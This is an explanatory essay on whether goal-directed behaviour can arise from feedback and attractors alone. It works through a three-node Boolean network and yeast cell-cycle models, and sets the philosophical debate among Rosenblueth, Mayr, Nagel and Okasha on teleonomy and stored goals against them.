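# Can goal-directed behaviour arise from a network's feedback and attractors, without a programmed goal?

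## What is an attractor, and when is reaching one called pursuing a goal?

Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards some end and gets back on course after a disturbance. Standard examples are a swallow flying south and a body holding its temperature. Biologists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1940s about whether such behaviour requires a mind, a set of instructions, or only the right arrangement of causes.

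The proteins that control cell division in yeast switch one another on and off. Davidich and Bornholdt (2007), in *Boolean network model predicts cell cycle sequence of fission yeast*, modelled ten of these proteins and ran the model from every possible combination of on and off. Most runs ended in one combination, which matches G1, the stage in which the cell grows and waits for the signal to divide. Davidich and Bornholdt call this the "biological target state", and the model usually returned to it after a disturbance. No protein in the model stores a description of that state, and each one responds only to the few proteins that act on it. It is therefore unclear whether the network pursues G1 or just ends up there.

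### States, attractors and basins

A *Boolean network* is a model of a system with $N$ parts, each either on or off. Its *state* is the full list of values at one moment, so a network of ten proteins has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. An *update rule* turns each state into the next. If all the parts change at the same moment and chance plays no role, the update rule is a function from the set of states to itself.

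Every such network has finitely many states, so a long enough run must return to a state it has already visited. Because the next state depends only on the present one, the run then repeats the same loop of states forever. That loop is called an *attractor*. If the loop has only one state, the network stays in that state, which is called a fixed point. *Upper bound for the stability of Boolean networks* (2025) gives the example of a network of two parts that swap values at every step. The states 00 and 11 are fixed points, and 01 and 10 alternate in a cycle, so the network has three attractors.

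The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of all starting states that lead to it. If chance plays no part in the network's behaviour, each state lies in exactly one basin, because the network can follow only one path from that state.

Even a randomly wired network has at least one attractor, so having one is not unusual. The yeast network stands out because most of its possible states lie in a single basin.

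Runs converge because an update rule can send several states to the same successor. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, makes the general point that the function taking one state to the next need not be reversible. Since each state has only one successor, two runs that meet stay together from then on, and you can't tell from their shared state that they came from different places.

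### A network of three parts

The fission yeast model uses a very simple rule, which Davidich and Bornholdt took from an earlier model of budding yeast by Li, Long and colleagues, in *The Yeast Cell-Cycle Network Is Robustly Designed*. A link counts +1 if it activates its target and −1 if it inhibits it. For each part, one adds up the links that come from parts currently on. If the sum is positive the part turns on, if it is negative the part turns off, and if it is zero the part stays as it was. In symbols:

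$$S_i(t+1) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_j a_{ij} S_j(t) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \sum_j a_{ij} S_j(t) < 0 \\ S_i(t) & \text{if } \sum_j a_{ij} S_j(t) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $S_i(t)$ is the value of part $i$ at step $t$, and $a_{ij}$ is the link from part $j$ to part $i$ (zero if there is none). This *threshold rule* leaves out nearly all the chemistry, including how strongly and how fast one protein acts on another.

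A network of three parts is enough to show how this works. A activates B, B activates C, and C inhibits A, B and itself. The self-inhibition stands for the ordinary breakdown of a protein, and Davidich and Bornholdt add it to every protein that no other protein inhibits. The table lists all eight states in the order ABC, with the summed input to each part. The last column shows what happens without the link from C to A.

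| State | Input to A | Input to B | Input to C | Next state | Next state without the link from C to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 000 | 000 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 011 | 011 |
| 011 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 001 | 001 |
| 100 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 101 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 000 | 100 |
| 110 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 111 | 111 |
| 111 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 011 | 111 |

If the complete network is at rest in 000 and something outside it switches A on, much as a signal of sufficient cell size starts the cycle in yeast, the state becomes 100. B now has an input of +1 and turns on, which gives 110. B then turns C on, which gives 111. C now inhibits all three parts, but only A turns off at once, because B and C each still have an activating link that cancels the inhibition. This gives 011. With A off, nothing activates B, so B turns off, which gives 001. C then has nothing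 activating it and turns itself off. The network is back at 000 after five steps.

Of the two remaining states, 010 leads to 011, which is on this route, and 101 leads directly to 000. So all eight states end at 000.

The network converges on 000 from any of its eight possible starting states. After one step it can be in only five states, because no state leads to 010, 100 or 101. The number of possible states then falls to four, three and two. After the fifth step only 000 remains, so the network's state no longer carries any information about where it started.

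If we delete the link from C to A, A has no inputs left and keeps its starting value. The four states with A off still end in 000, but the four with A on now end in 111, which has become a fixed point. The start signal that used to set off a round trip now leaves the network stuck at 111. Deleting one link changes where the network can end up, although no rule specifies an end state before or after the deletion.

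The complete network doesn't need simultaneous updating to return to 000. Each step from 100 back to 000 changes only one part. If the parts update one at a time, in any order that keeps giving each part a turn, all eight states still end in 000.

The self-inhibition matters more. If nothing else inhibited A, Davidich and Bornholdt's convention would give it a self-inhibiting link, and all eight states would again end in 000. For them to end there, A needs a link that turns it off, which can come from either C or A itself.

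The state 000 is a fixed point however the network is wired, because every sum is zero when every part is off. The links determine whether the network has other attractors. In the yeast models, by contrast, the G1 state has some proteins on, so whether it is a fixed point depends on the wiring.

### Feedback and robustness

The link from C to A closes a loop of *negative feedback*, in which a change in a variable causes effects that reduce the change. Turning A on turns B on, which turns C on, which turns A off.

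*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early text of what became cybernetics, uses a more demanding definition of negative feedback. Feedback is negative when the "margin of error" between an object and its goal controls the object's behaviour, so that signals from the goal hold back movements that would overshoot it. (Positive feedback adds to the input without correcting anything.) This definition assumes a goal. The three-part network meets the weaker definition, but it is hard to see how it meets this one, since nothing in the network measures how far the present state is from 000.

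Negative feedback does not guarantee that a system settles, either. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light. If it overshoots badly, each correction is stronger than the last and causes a larger overshoot, so the machine swings more and more widely until it misses the light. They noticed the same pattern in patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

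*Robustness* is the capacity to reach or keep a state despite disturbance, and a claim of robustness is informative only if it specifies the disturbance. For flips of a single part, *Correcting hidden sampling biases in null models of canalizing Boolean networks* (2026) defines a measure called coherence, the probability that two random states differing in exactly one part lead to the same attractor. The complete three-part network has a coherence of 1, because every state leads to 000. Without the link from C to A, coherence drops to 2/3, because flipping A always changes which attractor the network reaches, while flipping B or C never does.

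A network can also be disturbed by damage to its wiring. Li and colleagues tested this in their yeast network by deleting links, adding links, and turning activating links into inhibiting ones. In the three-part network, deleting any one of the five links creates at least one new attractor. The worst case is the loss of C's self-inhibition, after which seven of the eight states end at 001 and only 000 stays at 000. A network can therefore be perfectly robust to flipped parts but fragile to the loss of any link, so a report that it "returns to its end state after disturbance" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of disturbance.

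### Four things "goal" can mean

Whether 000 is the network's goal depends on what one means by the word, and the literature uses it for at least four things.

The easiest kind of goal to picture is a *stored goal*, one that some part of the system represents or encodes and that its mechanism uses. A thermostat has one. According to *Goal-directedness*, Heylighen and Joslyn's encyclopaedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, the thermostat's setting determines the temperature it maintains despite draughts and open windows. The cosmologist George Ellis, whom Butterfield quotes, similarly describes feedback control as a system using information about the gap between its actual and desired states to narrow that gap. An animal that acts on a mental representation of its goal has a stored goal too. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), when researchers who study animal minds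 ask whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed, they are roughly asking whether the animal acts on such a representation.

The biologist Ernst Mayr had a broader kind of goal in mind, which he called a *programmed goal*. This is an end point encoded in a program, mainly a genetic one, that existed before the process began and guides it. Okasha lists some of Mayr's examples, including a bacterium moving towards oxygen and a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched. The bacterium's movement counts as goal-directed even if the bacterium has no mental picture of the oxygen.

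A *target state* is a state that a system reliably reaches, whether or not that state is a goal. G1 in the yeast models is a target state, and so is 000. The philosopher Ernest Nagel took two features of such systems as marks of goal-directedness: they reach the same end by different routes, and they compensate for disturbances on the way.

People often confuse *biological function* with goals. On the standard theory, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A stag's antlers have a function, but as Okasha remarks, it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because they are a structure, not an activity. An activity can have both a goal and a function, and the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. He argued that the goal of this behaviour is a steady level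 of light, which experiments with lamps can establish, while its function is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but keeps the distinction.

The three-part network has a target state, 000, but no part of it encodes 000, no program specified 000 in advance, and natural selection never acted on the network. Anyone who knows its five links can work out that it will end at 000. But if that meant the links jointly encoded 000, any deterministic system would encode its own future, including a falling stone, and the word "encode" would no longer distinguish thermostats and genomes from other systems. The yeast cell is less clear-cut because it has a genome and an evolutionary history. A follower of Mayr can look for the program there, even though the network model contains no program.

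People dispute whether reaching a target state can ever be enough for having a goal. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, thinks it is enough for one class of target states. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, meaning roughly one that a system can maintain only while energy keeps flowing through it. The view is appealing because it explains the outward signs of goal-directedness by ordinary causes, without requiring a mind or a future event that affects the past.

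Many systems converge on a state without having a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum coming to rest. The pendulum reaches the same state from many starting positions and returns to it after a gust of wind, as does a marble in a bowl, yet nobody thinks either has a goal. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. The problem is even starker for networks, because every finite deterministic network ends in some attractor. An account that counts target states as goals therefore has to specify which ones qualify.

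The mathematics of convergence cannot by itself show whether a system is pursuing a goal, because a device that compares its state with a stored goal and a network that compares nothing can have the same mathematical description. Butterfield represents Ellis's feedback control, in its most perfect form, by a function that sends every state of a system to the desired one. Running the three-part network for five steps gives the same kind of function, since every starting state ends at 000. Butterfield concedes that these formal descriptions capture only part of what Ellis meant.

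There may also be no fact about whether a system is pursuing a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admitted that the phrase was vague. Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology describe the organisms or whether people project goals onto them, perhaps usefully. If people are projecting, even a complete account of the yeast network's wiring and dynamics would not be enough to determine whether G1 is its goal.

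## Must a goal be written down before behaviour can be directed at it?

The yeast network stores no description of G1. Some writers conclude that G1 is therefore not a goal, while others consider the lack of a description irrelevant. From the 1940s to the 1990s, biologists and philosophers argued in two rough camps over whether a goal requires such a description. One camp judged goal-directedness by how a system behaves, and the other by whether something inside the system specifies the goal.

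### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study the behaviour of any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs alone, leaving aside its internal organisation. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their 1943 paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there. The predictor was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

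The paper defines behaviour as active if its energy comes from the object itself, which excludes a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense. Its owner has a purpose for it and its hands move in an orderly way, but they do not move towards a final condition. The behaviour of a torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues then reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in their stricter sense of the term. This does not require the future to act on the present, because the torpedo responds at each moment to the signal it is receiving.

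Fast movements are a problem for the definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, yet they counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, even though it ends too soon for signals from the snake's eyes to correct it. They could answer that the snake saw the frog beforehand, but then something inside the snake has to keep the aim during the strike, and someone who looks only at inputs and outputs can't say what it is.

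### A program that exists before the process

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word *teleonomic* in 1958 for systems directed at an end. The older word, "teleological", suggested to many biologists that the end causes what leads up to it. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, reads Pittendrigh as separating description from explanation, so that a biologist may describe a turtle as coming ashore to lay its eggs without saying what makes it do so. Pittendrigh said he had invented the word, but Hennig found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 to describe what a person seems to be trying to do.

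In *The Idea of Teleology*, Ernst Mayr (1992) kept the word "teleonomic" and defined a teleonomic process as one that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. The program is material and contains both a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. A salmon's future arrival at its spawning stream doesn't have to cause its migration, because the fish already carries that goal in coded form.

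Mayr allowed for programs that the genes do not specify in full. In a *closed program*, the DNA holds complete instructions, as Mayr thought it does for most instinctive behaviour in insects. An *open program* can incorporate information from experience. A gosling, for example, hatches with a tendency to follow but learns from experience what to follow, normally a parent. Mayr also allowed for *somatic programs*, which form in the body during development. When a male turkey displays to a hen, a program in its nervous system, not the DNA in its cells, directly controls the behaviour.

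Mayr called a process *teleomatic* if it reaches an end through physical law alone, as when a red-hot iron bar cools to room temperature or a river flows into the sea. Such processes have end points but no goals, and Mayr thought it senseless to ask what they are for.

*A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993), compiled for a mailing list, reproduces Mayr's reply to Rosenblueth and colleagues from a 1988 book. Mayr wrote that the person who sets the thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who fires the torpedo determines which ship it heads for. In his view, feedback only makes the result more precise, and the characteristic feature of goal-seeking is that some mechanism initiates it.

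This is right about the thermostat, but starting a process is different from determining where it ends. In the three-part network, an outside signal starts the round trip by switching A on, and the links between the parts bring the network back to 000. The signal doesn't need to contain any information about 000. If Mayr is right that goal-directedness needs a program, it must be because the program specifies where the process ends.

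Hennig objects that if "teleonomic" means "directed at an end because of a program", nobody can discover that a teleonomic process lacks a program. Anyone who claimed to would be talking about something else. Different causes also don't make different kinds of goal-directedness, just as a real heart and an artificial one have the same function even though one evolved and an engineer built the other. Pittendrigh's usage, by contrast, lets a biologist describe the yeast network as directed at G1 and then investigate why. But Hennig points out that even "falling over" describes an event by the state it is heading for, so a purely descriptive notion of ends would cover nearly everything that happens. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, observe that teleonomy has recently attracted new interest, and question whether it can usefully replace teleology.

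### Plasticity and persistence

In lectures of 1977 Nagel sorted the available accounts into three and defended the one closest to Rosenblueth and colleagues.

The *intentional view* models all goal-directed behaviour on an agent who has a goal in mind. The agent's intention causes the action and comes before it, so there is no backward causation. Okasha reports that Nagel thought the view could not cover organisms without beliefs, parts of organisms, or machines. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had tried to extend it. He held that the core idea of a goal is wanting something, and that a broader idea includes any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like a want. Nagel's counterexample was a tadpole turning into a frog. Some complex of genetic material in the tadpole may represent the frog, but it is hard to see any useful sense in which the material resembles a desire.

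Mayr held the *program view*, while Nagel preferred the *system-property view*, on which a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised, whether it is a person, a plant or a machine. The two marks of such a system are *plasticity*, which means reaching the same end by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence*, which means compensating for disturbances.

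Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. (The figure fits plasma, the liquid part of blood; whole blood contains less.) If a person drinks a litre of water, the kidneys excrete the surplus. If the person sweats heavily, the kidneys hold water back and thirst leads to drinking. This shows plasticity, because the body can reach the same value from a surplus or a deficit, and by different means. It also shows persistence, because changes in the kidneys offset changes elsewhere and keep the water content near that value while the person goes on eating, drinking and sweating.

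The three-part network has plasticity, since it reaches 000 from every state and by more than one route. Arguably it also has persistence, because switching A on sets off changes that switch A off again. If these two properties were sufficient, the network would be goal-directed without a program. Nagel added a third condition, orthogonality, to exclude cases such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

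### Is a program enough, and can anyone see it?

Nagel tried to show that a process can follow a program and still have no goal. His example was the knee jerk, the kick that follows when a doctor taps below the knee. The response is built in, but according to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Nagel did not consider it goal-directed because it lacks persistence. Mayr replied that some reflexes clearly do have goals, such as the blink that protects the eye, but that the knee jerk seems to be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sounds of a beating heart.

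This reply is a serious problem for Mayr, because if usefulness decides whether a built-in response has a goal, the program alone does not. The example is also weaker than either of them assumed, because the same reflex helps a standing person resist a sudden stretch of the thigh muscle.

Mayr excluded processes that reach their end automatically, as a clock does, yet Nagel took him to want clocks included. MacNeill (2006), in *Teleological and Teleonomic*, summarises Mayr's original 1974 paper as confining programmed behaviour to organisms and man-made machines, which fits Nagel's reading. The original proposal covered even loaded dice, because someone fixes them to give a wanted result. By 1992 Mayr had narrowed his view and called human artefacts mere analogues. This excludes clocks, as Rosenblueth and colleagues had done, but it seems to exclude torpedoes too. Computers are even harder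 to place, because Mayr also insisted that a program in information theory and a program in biology are strictly equivalent.

Nagel objected mainly that nobody can observe the program. People judge that a swallow is heading south without inspecting anything inside it, so Nagel concluded that both the judgement and the definition must rest on behaviour. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. The reply seems right, since doctors can detect an infection from a fever without defining infection as fever.

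Nagel's confidence in everyday judgements is also hard to reconcile with a passage in his earlier book, *The Structure of Science* (1961), which Suppes quotes. Nagel wrote there that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they believed each thing has its natural place. Later physicists stopped classifying them this way once they understood the mechanics better. If such judgements have changed with the state of physics, they are poor evidence for a definition.

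Okasha has other arguments against defining goals by behaviour alone. A salmon swimming towards a home stream that has dried up still has a goal, although there is no stream for it to reach or receive signals from. Behaviour also leaves open which goal a system has. *Doing Without Representations Which Specify What To Do* (Keijzer, 1998) gives the example of a knot, a wading bird that breeds in the Arctic. At one moment the bird may be flapping its wings, flying, flying north and flying towards Lapland. All four descriptions are true, but each mentions a different goal.

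Mayr had good reason to look inside the system, but it may not contain a program. Although genes play a crucial causal part in development, physiology and behaviour, Okasha thinks it highly doubtful that the genome is a program controlling them. Whether a gene is active often depends on triggers in the environment. Open programs don't remove the difficulty, because Mayr still wanted the program to start the process, and something outside the genome often does that.

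As a replacement, Okasha suggests an inner representation of the goal, in effect a stored goal, which need not be conscious. Some animal behaviour works this way. Including the tadpole would require the more controversial claim that its genome represents a frog. If no such representation is found across the standard cases, Okasha would give up the assumption that goal-directed processes form a natural kind.

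### Why the benefit does not identify the goal

The end a program encodes can differ from the benefit it brings, so it is risky to infer one from the other. Mayr encouraged this inference when he wrote that natural selection constantly adjusts each program according to the selective value of its end point. But Wright's plankton follow the light and probably benefit by escaping predators. Someone who took escape to be their goal would wrongly expect a lamp not to move them when no predator is near.

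Okasha argues that a behaviour's goal is clearly separate from its function only when the benefit merely accompanies the goal, as safety accompanies dim light. If the behaviour brings about the goal and the goal in turn causes the benefit, selection favours both, and which one we call the function is partly a matter of convention.

The same separation could occur in yeast. Selection might have favoured the wiring because it puts the steps of division in the right order, with the reliable return to G1 as a by-product. In that case, an evolutionary explanation of the wiring would not show that reaching G1 is the network's purpose.

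### Is the wiring a program?

A defender of Mayr could say that the yeast network's wiring is its program. The links exist before a run begins, they are material, and they control what happens. Mayr quoted the biologist E. B. Wilson as a forerunner of the idea of a program. Wilson wrote in 1925 that the division of an egg depends on an underlying organisation that precedes it, and wiring is an organisation of that sort.

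Nagel also asked Mayr why radioactive decay should not count as programmed, and the philosopher Eve-Marie Engels asked the same about a falling stone, whose path anyone can predict. Mayr answered that being predictable does not make a process programmed, because every lump of uranium decays by the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. A network's wiring is specific in this way, since the same proteins linked differently could settle into a different state. But the shape of a bowl is specific too. A potter can use the same clay to make a bowl with its lowest point in the middle or at one side, and a marble will come to rest at that point. If specificity were enough to make something a program, the bowl would contain a program for the marble.

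Each link in the wiring amounts to a local instruction, such as "turn B on if A is on", and no link or group of links describes the state 000. Instructions can still lead reliably to an outcome they don't describe. For example, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of many mazes, although the rule contains no information about where the exit is.

Deleting a link can change the state the network settles into, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature a room settles at. But the network never compares its state with the link the way a thermostat compares the room's temperature with the dial setting.

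Mayr could drop the requirement for a blueprint, and sometimes seems to. He described each stage of an embryo's development as, so to speak, a somatic program for the next. By that standard, every state of the three-part network is a program for the next state, and the current temperature of a cooling iron bar is a program for its next temperature. But Mayr meant the iron bar to be his clearest example of a process without a program. He needs the blueprint requirement to keep teleonomic processes distinct from teleomatic ones, and under that requirement the network's wiring does not count as a program.

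### Three readings of "without explicit programming"

The claim that a system reaches its target state without explicit programming could mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A target state is *unstored* if the system's mechanism uses no stored goal, which we can find out by studying how the mechanism works now. A target state is *unselected* if neither a designer nor natural selection fixed it, and *unlearned* if the system did not acquire it through learning. Whether a target state is unselected or unlearned depends on the system's history, so two systems with identical mechanisms could differ in these respects.

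| System and target state | Does the mechanism consult a stored goal? | Did a designer or natural selection fix the target state? | Did learning fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat at the temperature someone set | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yeast network in G1 | Not in the models | Presumably | No |
| First animal with a new goal-coding program, from a lucky mutation | Yes | No | No |
| Gosling beside the object it learned to follow | Yes, on Mayr's account | Only the tendency to follow | Yes, the choice of object |
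| Randomly wired network in its attractor | No | No | No |
| Stone at the bottom of a well | No | No | No |

Mayr considered the lucky mutation in the 1988 passages that Junger copied out. He wrote that whether a process is teleonomic does not depend on whether its program came from gradual selection, learning or a single large mutation. The first animal to carry such a mutation would have a stored goal that was neither selected nor learned. The yeast network is nearly the reverse, since natural selection presumably shaped its wiring but nothing in the models uses a description of G1. Calling both "programmed" or both "unprogrammed" would hide this difference. A network whose links change with use could in principle have a target state that is learned but not stored.

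The claim that no target state is stored becomes harder to defend as behaviour becomes more complex. Keijzer defends it for behaviour directed at distant results, such as the knot's migration. On the traditional view in cognitive science, the animal has an internal model that includes the goal, and this model controls the muscles much as a compact disc determines the sound from a player. Keijzer proposes instead that the behaviour comes from the nervous system, body and environment interacting on many scales at once, and bases this account on the growth of an embryo, which shows how such interactions can lead to a distant result. But the working models of this kind that Keijzer could cite in 1998 produced only fairly simple behaviour, and Keijzer concedes that parts of the account can still be interpreted as representations when viewed on a large enough scale. Whether a goal is stored may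 therefore depend partly on the scale at which one describes the system.

In the models, the yeast network reaches G1 without explicit programming in the sense that G1 is neither stored nor learned, but evolution probably did select it. None of this makes G1 a goal. A stone's resting place at the bottom of a well is not stored, learned or selected, and hardly anyone since Newton has thought that reaching it was the stone's goal.

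## How does a cell-cycle network reach its end state from most starting points?

We have to follow the yeast network's links to explain why it ends up in G1, whereas gravity and the shape of the well explain why a stone ends up at the bottom.

Biologists used models of this kind before they knew the wiring of any real cell. In 1969 Stuart Kauffman studied networks of on-off genes with random links and random rules. *Robustness in Regulatory Interaction Networks* (Demongeot, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2009) defines a Kauffman network as one in which each gene has $k$ inputs and a rule that gives its next value for each of the $2^k$ combinations of those inputs. A gene with two inputs has four combinations, so it has $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. Kauffman suggested that the attractors of such a network correspond to types of cell. On this view, a liver cell and a nerve cell, which carry the same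 genes, are two states the same network can settle into.

This idea needs networks with several attractors. Demongeot and colleagues report that a network can have more than one fixed point only if it contains a positive circuit, a closed loop with an even number of inhibiting links. Two proteins that inhibit each other form such a loop, since whichever is on keeps the other off. The yeast network contains loops of this kind and has more than a dozen attractors, but most runs end in the same one.

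### One division, step by step

Davidich and Bornholdt changed some details of their model between the 2007 preprint and the 2008 published version. Both versions go through the same stages of division, and the steps below come from the published one.

One of the ten nodes, Start, is the signal that the cell has grown large enough. Another, SK, is a group of start kinases, enzymes that start division. The central complex of two proteins, Cdc2 and Cdc13, drives the cell through division and has two nodes, one for moderate activity and one for high activity. Ste9 and Rum1 suppress the complex. Wee1, which shares a node with the similar protein Mik1, keeps the complex from reaching high activity, and Cdc25 raises it to that level. Slp1 leads to the complex's breakdown. PP, an enzyme whose identity was still uncertain in 2008, resets the proteins that oppose the complex.

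The nodes follow the threshold rule, with two exceptions. The complex turns on when its inputs sum to zero, because the cell makes Cdc13 all the time. The high-activity node turns on when its inputs sum to more than zero and turns off otherwise.

| Step | Nodes that are on | Stage | What has just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 | Start signal | Something outside the network turns Start on |
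| 2 | SK, Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 | G1 | Start turns SK on and itself off |
| 3 | Wee1 | G1 to S | SK turns off Ste9, Rum1 and itself; the cell copies its DNA |
| 4 | Complex, Wee1 | G2 | With Ste9 and Rum1 off, the complex turns on |
| 5 | Complex, Cdc25 | G2 | The complex turns Wee1 off and Cdc25 on |
| 6 | Complex, high activity, Cdc25 | G2 to M | Cdc25 lifts the complex to high activity |
| 7 | Complex, high activity, Cdc25, Slp1 | G2 to M | The highly active complex turns Slp1 on |
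| 8 | Slp1, Cdc25, PP | M | Slp1 turns off both nodes of the complex and turns PP on |
| 9 | Ste9, Rum1, Wee1, PP | M | PP turns on Ste9, Rum1 and Wee1 and turns off Cdc25; Slp1 turns itself off |
| 10 | Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 | G1, at rest | PP turns itself off |

The complex turns on Cdc25, which makes the complex highly active. At high activity, the complex turns on Slp1, which shuts the complex down. Davidich and Bornholdt point out that budding yeast has a negative feedback loop with a similar role.

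### Why most runs end in G1

In the resting state, only Ste9, Rum1 and Wee1 are on. Ste9 and Rum1 each inhibit the complex, which would otherwise turn itself on. None of the three active proteins acts on Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 or Cdc25, so these four receive zero input and keep their values.

Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 and Cdc25 would also keep other values, so they act as the network's memory. As long as Ste9 or Rum1 is on, the complex stays off and nothing changes the four. At least one of Ste9 and Rum1 can be on in three ways, and Wee1 and Cdc25 have four possible settings, which gives twelve fixed points. Davidich and Bornholdt list the same twelve, including G1. In *Boolean Network Model Predicts Knockout Mutant Phenotypes of Fission Yeast*, Davidich and Bornholdt (2013) rewrote an extended version of the model with a rule that has no "stay as you were" case, so they had to add self-activating links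 to these four proteins.

PP explains why most runs end in G1 instead of one of the other eleven fixed points. It activates Ste9, Rum1 and Wee1 and inhibits Cdc25. If nothing opposes it, it sets all four to their G1 values whatever they were before, so the network loses the information about where it started. A run that begins with Ste9 and Rum1 both off can't settle, because the complex turns itself on. The division sequence usually follows, and it activates PP.

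Each of PP's four links either activates a node that is on in G1 or inhibits one that is off in G1. This pattern is the closest the model comes to a stored description of G1. But PP does not compare those nodes with anything, and it acts on them in the same way whether or not they already have their G1 values.

The reset can also fail. In step 8, Slp1 is still on and keeps the complex off while PP acts. If PP comes on without Slp1, the complex can turn on at the same time as Ste9 and Rum1 and shut them down again one step later. The network then cycles through three states. In the 2008 model, 208 of the 1,024 starting states lead to this cycle. Davidich and Bornholdt suggest that it may be related to the irregular divisions of yeast mutants that lack both Wee1 and Cdc25.

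How well the network recovers from an error depends on when the error occurs. Davidich and Bornholdt flipped one node at one step of the sequence, and the network returned to G1 in 81 of the 100 possible cases (90 in the preprint). The network recovers less often when it is already at rest in G1. Flipping Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 or Cdc25 then puts it in a different fixed point, where it stays. Flipping any of the other six nodes leads back to G1.

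Some of those returns would be disastrous for a real cell. If an error turns the complex on while the network is at rest, the network joins the division sequence at step 6, on the border of mitosis. It still ends in G1, but it has skipped step 3, where the cell copies its DNA. This run would count as a success if we measured only returns to G1. *A continuous-time stochastic Boolean model provides a quantitative description*, a study of budding yeast, uses a more relevant measure, which is whether errors harm the cell. It found that 91 per cent of random flips did no lasting harm and 9 per cent led to lethal mistakes in the cycle.

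### Which model gives which number

The figures in the literature differ because they come from different models.

| Model | Nodes | States | Attractors | States that end in G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission yeast, 2007 preprint | 10 | 1,024 | 15 fixed points | 788 (77%) |
| Fission yeast, 2008 publication | 10 | 1,024 | 12 fixed points and 1 cycle | 762 (74%) |
| Fission yeast without the Start node | 9 | 512 | 12 fixed points and 1 cycle | 378 (74%) |
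| Budding yeast, Li and colleagues | 11 | 2,048 | 7 fixed points | 1,764 (86%) |

The two ten-node models represent high activity differently. The preprint by Davidich and Bornholdt represents it with a node for a site on Cdc2. Ste9, Rum1 and Slp1 do not act on that node in the preprint, but they do in the published model. The published text gives the share of states ending in G1 as 73 per cent, although 762 of 1,024 is slightly more than 74 per cent.

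The nine-node model is the published model without the Start node. Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, use this version and begin a division by switching SK on from outside. Its numbers agree with those of the ten-node model, in which Davidich and Bornholdt found that 762 states lead to G1. Of these, 384 have Start on, which is 75 per cent of the 512 such states, and 378 have Start off. Walker, Kim and Davies (2015), in *The Informational Architecture Of The Cell*, count sixteen attractors for the nine-node model and put the share of states leading to G1 at about 70 per cent. The published list is consistent with thirteen attractors, not sixteen. The count of sixteen may come from adding the published model's cycle to the preprint's fifteen fixed points.

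Budding yeast reaches a similar result with different circuitry. In the model by Li and colleagues, the cell-size signal turns on a protein called Cln3, and the network passes through twelve further states before it settles in G1. Davidich and Bornholdt describe this network as strongly damped, staying quiet unless an outside signal excites it. The fission yeast network would excite itself if Ste9 and Rum1 did not prevent it. A dominant G1 state therefore doesn't depend on one mechanism or, at least in budding yeast, on exact parameters. When Li and colleagues made inhibition ten times as strong as activation and let proteins last four steps instead of one, the same seven fixed points remained and 90 per cent of the states led to G1.

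### The backbone and the control kernel

Only some of the links are necessary for division. Wang, Du and colleagues (2010), in *Process-based network decomposition reveals backbone motif structure*, searched such networks for a *backbone*, the smallest set of links that still produces the sequence. According to Marshall and colleagues, the other links in the fission yeast network make it more robust, so its function can be separated from its robustness.

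The budding yeast network has room for many such extra links. *A method to identify and analyze biological programs through automated reasoning* treats 29 of its links as optional, which gives about 537 million possible sub-networks. Of these, 4,480 still pass through the phases in the right order and return to G1, and eleven links occur in all 4,480. Some links are indispensable because only one node is available to activate the next. Lau, Ganguli and Tang note in *Function Constrains Network Architecture and Dynamics* that Cln3 is the only node that comes on at the start. Only Cln3 can therefore have activated the next two, SBF and MBF.

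A *control kernel* is the smallest set of nodes that an experimenter has to hold fixed to make every run end in a chosen attractor. Kim, Park and Cho (2013) introduced the term in *Discovery of a kernel for controlling biomolecular regulatory networks*. In the nine-node fission yeast model, the kernel consists of Ste9, Rum1, Wee1 and Cdc25. If these four stay at their G1 values, the basin of G1 grows from 378 states to all 512.

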